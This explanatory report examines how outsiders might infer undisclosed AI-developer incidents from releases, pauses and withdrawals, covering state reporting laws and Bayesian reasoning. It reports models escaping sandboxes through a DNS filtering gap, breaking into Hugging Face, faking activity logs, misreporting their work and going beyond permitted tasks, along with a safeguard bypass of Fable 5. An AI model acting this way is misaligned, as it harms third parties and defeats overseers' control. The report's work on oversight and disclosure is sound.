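# Indirect external signals that an AI developer may have an undisclosed internal incident

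## What an undisclosed internal incident is and why outsiders look for signals

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, train, test and use those models in-house before releasing them, and never release some of them. Failures also occur during this in-house work, such as when a model under test gets past the limits its developer set or an intruder gets into the developer's network. Customers notice when a public product fails, but a failure on a company's own research machines may be visible only to its staff. Regulators, journalists and researchers who want to know about such failures can wait for the developer to tell them, or they can try to infer them from what the developer does in public. Inference is less reliable, but people try it because developers have wide freedom to keep quiet.

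### Incidents, signals and traces

An *internal incident* is a safety or security failure in a developer's own training, testing or internal use of a model, such as a model acting outside its authorised limits or an intrusion into company systems. OpenAI had one some time before mid-May 2026. The company had instructed an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

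An internal incident is an *undisclosed incident* while the developer knows of it and has told neither the public nor the responsible authority. OpenAI described the GitHub episode publicly on 20 July, at least ten weeks after it happened. Unless OpenAI had privately told the responsible authority, the episode was an undisclosed incident from the day OpenAI's staff learned of it until 20 July.

An *indirect signal* is a publicly visible change in a company's conduct that could result from an incident or from something else. For example, if a developer postpones a release without giving a reason, the cause could be a model that misbehaved in testing or a shortage of chips.

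A *trace* is direct evidence of the incident that exists outside the company, such as posts or server logs on a third party's site. The results on GitHub were a trace. Someone who finds a trace knows that something happened but still has to work out whose model left it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The first sign of the best-documented case was an intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had moved through part of the company's production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The intruder was an autonomous agent system, software in which a language model plans and carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face's staff had reconstructed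 the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know which model had powered it. They suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model that never had any.

Neither guess covered what had happened. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability internally, with the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity switched off. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have given the models no open route to the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, alongside a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

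OpenAI later gave the dates in a technical report. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. It linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July. The *disclosure lag*, the time between when a developer learns of an incident and when the public does, was therefore two days.

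That figure makes the company look somewhat better than it should. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's responders had already found that agents in the same kind of evaluation had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline, put fixes in place and reported a flaw to the software's vendor, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not mention this episode in its July statements, so even this model case of quick disclosure includes an incident that was disclosed more slowly. It is also impossible to know what OpenAI would have published, or when, if Hugging Face had not announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own staff noticed anything.

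### What the state laws make reportable

Three American states have passed laws that oblige frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The definition is the same in all three, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, with New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms. It has four categories:

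1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), where death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
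3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The three laws differ in their timing and in who receives the report.

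| Law | In force from | Deadline for a report | Recipient | First anonymised summary due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028 |
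| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. New York's starting date is in the codified text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the Illinois date is in a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

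Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that arguably none of the three laws required reporting the Hugging Face incident to the state. Every category except deception requires actual harm, but nobody died or was injured in July, and the known damage was limited. Under the deception category, a developer must report only if every element is present.

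Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That report makes the case for deception stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

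KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the law's exemption for evaluations more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exemption covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment.

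They think the requirement to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. They consider the July events, which caused little monetary harm and no injury, too remote from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. One could argue the opposite, because the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped the developer's control, and both are on the statutory list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings on the logs.

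Arnold and Llerena also object to the design of the test. Someone usually has to investigate before anyone can know whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater danger. A reporting duty should prompt that investigation, but this one begins only after those questions have been answered. The developer makes the first judgment alone, and it has every incentive to read the definition narrowly.

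A report would not have informed the public anyway. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, and outsiders get only the anonymised yearly summaries that the states must produce. California also receives periodic summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Transformer reported that the law sets no minimum content for them and that a single adviser reviews them. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot distinguish an undisclosed incident from one that a developer has reported to the state.

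On 21 August, OpenAI itself proposed that California extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposed duty would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, such as a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the takeover of OpenAI's internal system in early July, at least while the agents stayed within the company's own network.

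### Why a developer stays silent

Silence does not by itself show bad faith. Some reasons for it are good ones, and the Hugging Face case has examples of several.

Investigations take time, and early accounts are often incomplete. OpenAI called its 21 July findings preliminary. A week later it added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident. If the company had published on 19 July, when it first saw suspicious activity, it could not yet have said whose systems the agents had entered.

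Affected third parties also have a claim to hear before the public does, because they may need to change passwords or check their systems before the news attracts other attackers. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the affected services directly. Publicly describing a flaw before it is fixed also makes it easier for attackers to exploit. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI reported to the vendor. OpenAI did not name the product on 21 July, but did so a week later.

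These considerations justify delaying disclosure by days or weeks, or withholding some detail. None of them obviously explains why OpenAI stayed silent about the GitHub episode for ten weeks. Transformer noted that during that time OpenAI publicly celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning its misconduct.

An incident may also go undisclosed, without any dishonesty, because nobody has settled what a developer ought to report. Companies that suffer a data breach in California must reveal it, as KQED pointed out, but no comparable public duty exists when a model misbehaves. Arnold and Llerena describe AI as a field where best practice has yet to develop. They also cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If cheating is routine, a developer cannot sensibly announce every instance and must choose which ones to report.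 Companies will choose differently, so two developers with identical failures may have very different public records.

Developers also have a self-interested reason to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. For example, Mission Local reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records.

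A count of known incidents is a poor guide to which developers have had them. Shortly after OpenAI's statement, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had none. Within days, Meta disclosed a breakout. The press has since reported further cases, including one from May in which agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

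### From incident to signal

If the law does not require disclosure of an incident and the developer does not volunteer it, outsiders can only infer it from the company's behaviour. That inference assumes a causal chain. An incident leads people inside the company to respond, for instance by halting a test, restricting a model or moving engineers onto repairs. Their response changes something the public can see, such as a release date, a published policy or a job advertisement. Someone outside then notices the change and connects it with an incident. The chain can break at any of these steps, and the events of 2026 show how.

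Sometimes a developer does not respond to an incident, or its response is too small to affect anything outsiders can see. On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as May. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not at that point grasp the significance of the agents communicating with one another, and it concedes that some early signs could have prompted earlier action. Even the administrator-level takeover of early July interrupted cyber evaluations for only about two days, which is too short to move a release date.

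A developer can also take serious action over an incident without outsiders noticing. OpenAI withdrew the model behind the GitHub episode from internal use until researchers could control it better, a drastic step for a research group that relied on it. But the public had never had access to the model, so nobody outside would have noticed its absence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype mainly responsible, and stressed that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the break-in. An analyst watching only for delayed or cancelled products would have missed both withdrawals.

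Even when a change is visible to the public, its cause is not. In July, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research infrastructure and accepted that research would slow down. Someone who didn't know about the attack might have noticed the slower pace and blamed a failed training run, a shortage of computing power or a change of plan. A company can encourage this mistake by offering an innocent explanation, which may be partly true. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and infer an incident from a delay that had an ordinary commercial cause.

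Outsiders can recognise an incident from indirect signals only if the developer responds substantially, the response shows in public, and an observer sees the change and interprets it correctly. The chance of recognition is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each were 70 per cent, a generous figure chosen only for illustration, outsiders would recognise about 34 per cent of incidents and miss about two in three. The absence of signals is therefore only weak evidence that no incident has occurred.

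The public learned of the Hugging Face attack in a different way. Hugging Face had the agents' actions in its own logs, investigated them and published its findings, so it didn't need to infer anything from OpenAI's conduct. This can happen only when a model's actions affect an outside party that is able to detect them and willing to speak. If agents take over a system on the developer's own network and go no further, no third party has the logs. Unless an employee talks, a change in the company's conduct may then be the only evidence outsiders get.

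## How far a signal should change an outsider's estimate

An outsider who sees a developer postpone a release has learned something. How much depends on how likely a serious incident was beforehand, and on how often releases slip when nothing has gone wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising an estimate when evidence arrives, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

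Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The *prior odds* are the odds before the observer considers the signal, and they come from the *base rate*, which is how often serious undisclosed incidents occur at a developer in a given period. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the signal is when there is a serious undisclosed incident than when there is none. The *posterior odds* are the odds after the observer considers the signal. Odds of 2 to 9 correspond to a probability of 2/(2 + 9), or about 18 per cent.

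A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change the estimate. Even a signal that follows nearly every incident has a ratio of 1 if it is just as common when there is no incident. A signal that follows only one incident in five can be strong evidence if it almost never appears otherwise.

### Why the claim must name a severity

To apply Bayes' rule, an outsider needs a definite claim, and "something went wrong at this company" is too vague. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, Axios, 26 September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to get round monitoring. Some of this happened in the real world and some in tests meant to provoke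 misbehaviour. The total included failed attempts, and most incidents were not known to have caused harm.

Many of these incidents were not yet public. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of 16 September covered six. For these two companies at least, some undisclosed misbehaviour was therefore close to certain before anyone looked at a signal, and no signal could change that estimate much. An observer who starts at 99 per cent and sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 ends at 99.5 per cent.

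Much of the misbehaviour is also mild. In Anthropic's own tests, its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs, but Mills notes that the company had set tasks the model could not solve without escaping. The Russian technology site iXBT adds, in *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), that Anthropic rated all of these cases as low severity. The model had crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, 100,000 such runs would yield 1,500 entries in an incident log.

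A stricter threshold leaves very few incidents. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into real organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A company could truthfully report three incidents or several thousand, depending on what it counted.

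An outsider might test the claim that, this quarter, the developer knows of an undisclosed incident in which one of its models broke into a system it had no permission to enter. This claim specifies a period and a severity, and it can be checked later if the facts come out. The companies' own severity ratings are less useful here because outsiders usually see them only after the company discloses the incident. The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident is public, but it is so narrow that it arguably excludes even the Hugging Face attack.

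Raising the threshold for what counts as an incident lowers the base rate, because serious incidents are rarer than minor ones. It probably also raises the likelihood ratio of most signals. For example, a developer has much more reason to postpone a product after a break-in than after a test run in which the model stopped and reported what it had done.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a developer has a serious undisclosed incident in 10 per cent of quarters. It delays a release in 60 per cent of quarters with an incident and in 30 per cent of quarters without one. The likelihood ratio of a delay is 60 divided by 30, or 2. A delay therefore doubles the odds of an incident from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10 to about 18 per cent.

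Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 quarters, 100 have an incident and 900 do not. Delays occur in 60 of the 100 and 270 of the 900, so 60 of the 330 delays have an incident behind them. The other 270 are *false alarms*, signals with no serious undisclosed incident behind them. Most delays are false alarms because quarters without an incident are nine times as common, though each is only half as likely to have a delay.

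Suppose the developer also revises its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. Revisions occur in 30 per cent of quarters with an incident and 20 per cent of quarters without, a ratio of 1.5. If the revision is independent of the delay, the observer can multiply the odds again, this time by 1.5, which gives odds of 3 to 9 and a probability of 25 per cent.

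A credible leak from an employee is stronger evidence than the delay. Suppose one emerges in 20 per cent of quarters with an incident and 1 per cent of quarters without, a likelihood ratio of 20. On its own, the leak would raise the odds of an incident from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69 per cent. An observer would need more than four independent signals as strong as the delay to reach the same estimate.

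All these results depend on the starting figure.

| Prior probability | After a delay | After a delay and an independent framework revision | After a credible leak alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 56% | 90% |

Two observers who agree on how strongly a delay and a revision indicate a serious incident could still put its probability at 3 and 56 per cent, because they disagree about how often serious incidents happen. A leak only partly narrows the disagreement. Whether an estimate of, say, 25 per cent would justify a regulator's question depends on the burden of asking and the harm that a missed incident would do.

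### When one cause produces several signals

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if seeing one signal would not change the probability of the other for an observer who already knew whether there was an incident. Signals from a single company rarely meet this condition, because one decision or outside event can change several parts of its conduct at once.

A single government order can cause more than one signal. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government, citing cybersecurity concerns, forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model from public release. Two weeks later the company reached an agreement to make the model available with a new guardrail that would also reject some harmless requests. Someone who did not know about the order would have seen a withdrawn model and then a new guardrail,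 and might have counted them as two separate reasons for suspicion.

A company preparing to list on the stock market also has reasons to release products cautiously, tidy up its published policies and hire security staff, even if nothing has gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers while both companies were aiming for listings. OpenAI's stated reason for the limit was Astra's cyber capabilities. A reorganisation could likewise bring departures, job advertisements and a rewritten policy within weeks of one another.

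Some signals have causes that affect the whole industry. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. If several companies rewrite their reporting policies in the months after such a demand, the demand is a better explanation than simultaneous incidents.

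The invented example shows how much a shared cause matters. Every frequency stays the same, but now a listing or similar event occurs in 10% of quarters, whether or not there is an incident, and always causes both a delay and a framework revision. Among the 100 quarters with an incident, 10 have both signals because of such an event. Of the other 90, 50 have a delay and 20 have a revision, so about 11 have both by chance, for a total of 21. Among the 900 quarters without an incident, 90 have both signals because of such an event and another 20 have both by chance, for a total of 110.

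| Situation when both signals appear | Quarters with an incident | Quarters without | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals independent | 18 | 54 | 25% |
| Shared cause possible, observer unsure | 21 | 110 | 16% |
| Shared cause confirmed | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Shared cause ruled out | 11 | 20 | 36% |

If the delay and the revision may share a cause, the observer's estimate after seeing both is 16 per cent, down from 18 per cent after the delay alone. The revision lowers the estimate because it makes the listing a more likely explanation of both. Finding out whether there was a listing is more informative than either signal. The estimate falls back to 10 per cent if there was one and rises to 36 per cent if there was not. Listings and published government orders are easy to check, but internal reorganisations are harder.

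The calculation assumes that the shared cause is unrelated to incidents. That may be true of a listing, but it may not be true of a government order, because officials who cite security concerns could be reacting to an incident. In that case, the order is itself a signal with its own likelihood ratio.

The shared cause of several signals can also be the incident itself. Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes after its models got into three organisations' systems, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. When incidents tend to produce signals in clusters and ordinary business does not, a cluster is stronger evidence than multiplying the signals' ratios would suggest. Suppose that in the original example every framework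 revision after an incident came with a delay, while the two signals remained independent in quarters without one. Both signals would then appear in 30 of the 100 quarters with an incident and 54 of the 900 without, and the probability of an incident given both would be 36 per cent instead of 25. Multiplying ratios may therefore make an observer's estimate too high or too low.

Press reports that rest on the same sources should also count as one signal. Mother Jones credited Axios for its figure of tens of thousands of incidents, so both articles rest on the same unnamed sources. Someone who treated a leak with a likelihood ratio of 20 and its retelling as two independent leaks would raise their estimate from 10 per cent to 98 per cent, when the evidence supports 69 per cent.

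### What the absence of signals shows

The absence of a signal is also evidence, and the same rule applies to it. In the invented example, a developer does not delay a release in 40 per cent of quarters with an incident and 70 per cent of quarters without one. The ratio is about 0.57, which lowers the probability of an incident from 10 to 6 per cent. If there is also no framework revision and no leak, and all three signals are independent, the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

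In this example, a leak multiplies the odds of an incident by 20, but the absence of a leak multiplies them by only about 0.8, because four in five incidents never leak. In general, the more likely an incident is to produce a signal, the more reassuring the signal's absence is. If a developer has no publicly scheduled release, outsiders couldn't see a delay, so the absence of one is no evidence.

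A lack of external signals is also no evidence against incidents that the developer has not found, because a company does not postpone a launch or move engineers over an event it doesn't know about. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents it disclosed in October as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An undiscovered incident is not strictly an undisclosed one, but a regulator worried about dangerous models will care about both, and a low estimate for one is only weak evidence that the other is unlikely.

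### Why the base rate is hard to know

A base rate usually comes from counting past cases, but no public body has a full count. No US reporting system generally requires one, according to CNA's explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), and companies largely choose what to report, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). California's anonymised summaries will not provide a rate for any one developer either.

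A count made from disclosures also keeps changing after the period is over. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form had instead used the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed, Hoefer writes. Anyone who counted Anthropic's second-quarter incidents at the end of June would have missed the May applications and the earliest of the three break-ins, which dated from April. Whether the visa applications belong in the count again depends on the threshold. A threshold that requires a break-in would exclude them, since the department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

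The chance that a developer has an undisclosed incident on a given day depends on how often incidents happen and how long the developer takes to disclose them. A developer that has one serious incident a year and discloses it after two days has an undisclosed incident on about 0.5 per cent of days. If it waits ten weeks, as OpenAI did with the GitHub episode, the figure is 19 per cent. Disclosing incidents in half the time would therefore halve the figure, even if the developer had just as many incidents.

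Past rates may not hold for newer models. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved. Other executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all problematic behaviour, since models often find routes no human had thought of. A year of data from older models could not show which group is right about newer ones.

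### An estimate from corporate fraud

Economists studying corporate fraud face the same difficulty, because the public record contains only the cases that somebody caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies until the scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed it. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were looking too.

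The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that began before the scrutiny started at the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The new scrutiny could expose these frauds but came too late to deter them.

The rate of frauds that come to light in any group equals the true rate of fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Dyck and colleagues made two assumptions about these quantities. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more and no less fraudulent than other companies, so that the true rate cancels out when one group is divided by the other. They also assumed that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that the chance of being caught there was 1. The detection rate in normal times is then simply

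detection rate = frauds revealed per ordinary company ÷ frauds revealed per former Andersen client

The estimated share of misconduct that gets detected varied by type, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases that led to enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three go undetected in normal times.

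The assumption of equal fraud rates has some support. Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than others on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The assumption that every fraud at former Andersen clients surfaced is much less plausible, as they accept. If some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than the estimated third.

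Dividing the observed rate of fraud by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that somebody later caught, so the estimated total is about 10 per cent. (The match with the prior in the invented example is a coincidence.) The threshold for what counts matters as much here as it does for AI. The same method puts accounting violations more serious than clerical errors at 41 per cent of companies a year, and severe misreporting of the kind auditors can detect at 2.5 per cent.

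The one-third detection rate for fraud is not a reliable estimate for AI incidents. Fraud involves misleading investors, whereas an AI incident may begin as an accident that nobody has noticed. Accountants also share rules about what counts as a misstatement, while AI developers have no equally settled definition of an incident. These differences might make AI incidents harder to detect than fraud. But a model that breaks into another company can leave logs there, and a false entry in a company's own books does not. The share of AI incidents that stay hidden could therefore be well above or well below two thirds.

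Even for corporate fraud, where researchers had thousands of companies to study, estimates have changed between drafts of the same paper. In an earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. In the published version, they estimated that a third were detected and that one in ten large companies was engaged in fraud.

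The reasoning does carry over. The number of disclosed cases is a minimum, and a sudden rise in scrutiny can show how far the real number exceeds it, provided that some comparable companies are not scrutinised. As in the Andersen episode, scrutiny rose after the Hugging Face attack. People began searching old logs and found incidents from before July. But the searching soon spread from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the few remaining frontier developers differ too much in their models and testing to serve as a comparison group. For now, an observer has no good way to choose between a base rate of 1 per cent and one of 30 per cent, and should do the calculation with both.

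## Delayed releases, withdrawn models and paused training

Customers, investors and rival companies follow release dates, so they can notice when an AI model is late. But models also run late for ordinary technical and commercial reasons.

### How an incident slows a release

The fullest public account of the process is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, four weeks after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each research job to decide whether it could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement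 learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

Staff then rebuilt the research environment. They put stronger sandboxes around code written by models, separated networks so that one compromised job could not open a path to the internet, and began testing the barriers with simulated attacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, then unreleased, had yet to move to the new environments.

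Some of the slowdown is lasting. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run these models. On a fixed number of chips, a six-week job that consisted entirely of running these models would take about eight days longer.

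An incident can also lead a company to abandon a model. After a model escaped in September, OpenAI decided never to resume training it, so any product that depended on it would need another training run.

These steps do not always delay a release, because the schedule may have enough slack to absorb them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of the two-week pause. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it did not separate their effects.

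### What is visible from outside

Outsiders can tell that a release has slipped only if they knew the planned date. They can more easily detect when a model disappears from a product or an API, the interface through which other software uses it. Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the programmer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been sending the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 6:58 pm Pacific time, and the next request failed a minute later. The error message linked to Anthropic's explanation.

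A late system card is harder to interpret. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. If it comes out weeks after the model, staff may have been repeating tests because of a problem, or they may have been slow to write it.

When training stops, nothing changes for customers, who keep using the models already on sale. Someone who could measure a data centre's power use might notice a sharp drop, but a hardware fault could also cause one. In practice, the public learns of a training pause when the company announces it, and the 2026 announcements came late.

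### Three pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's two-week pause ended before the company revealed it, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training was continuing. Around the start of September, Anthropic also admitted that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

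The next pause at OpenAI began with a failure on 20 September. An agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how the search tool returned irrelevant results and the agent tried to query other search engines with its own code. Those requests failed, but the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, because its safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

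During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders who relied on the company's announcements could not tell that its most capable models were training again.

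In all three cases the developer disclosed the incident before the pause or along with it, so nobody had to infer the incident from the pause. When OpenAI made its August announcement, it had not yet disclosed another incident, the takeover of its internal system in early July. But the Hugging Face attack already explained the pause, so outsiders had no particular reason to look for another explanation.

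### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

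Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. This may have been a side effect of the improvement, since a model that pushes harder through obstacles is also more likely to push past a limit.

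This was an internal incident only in the broadest sense, since OpenAI's explanation describes nothing like a break-in at another company. The decision looks more like the result of a safety test working as intended. The September escape may still have contributed to the decision. If the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, it removed 11 days of evaluation from the last weeks before the planned launch.

If OpenAI had given no explanation, outsiders would have had very little evidence to work with. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. Anyone unaware of the October target would have seen one Astra model in September, another in November and a gap in the version numbers.

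### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June because of the government order mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. To a customer, the withdrawal could easily have looked like the result of an emergency inside Anthropic.

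The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work, and reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

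Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #173*, officials complained that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not taken it seriously enough when they called him. But both sides traced the order to a technique that outsiders had found in a public product, so anyone who took the withdrawal as a sign of an internal incident would have been wrong.

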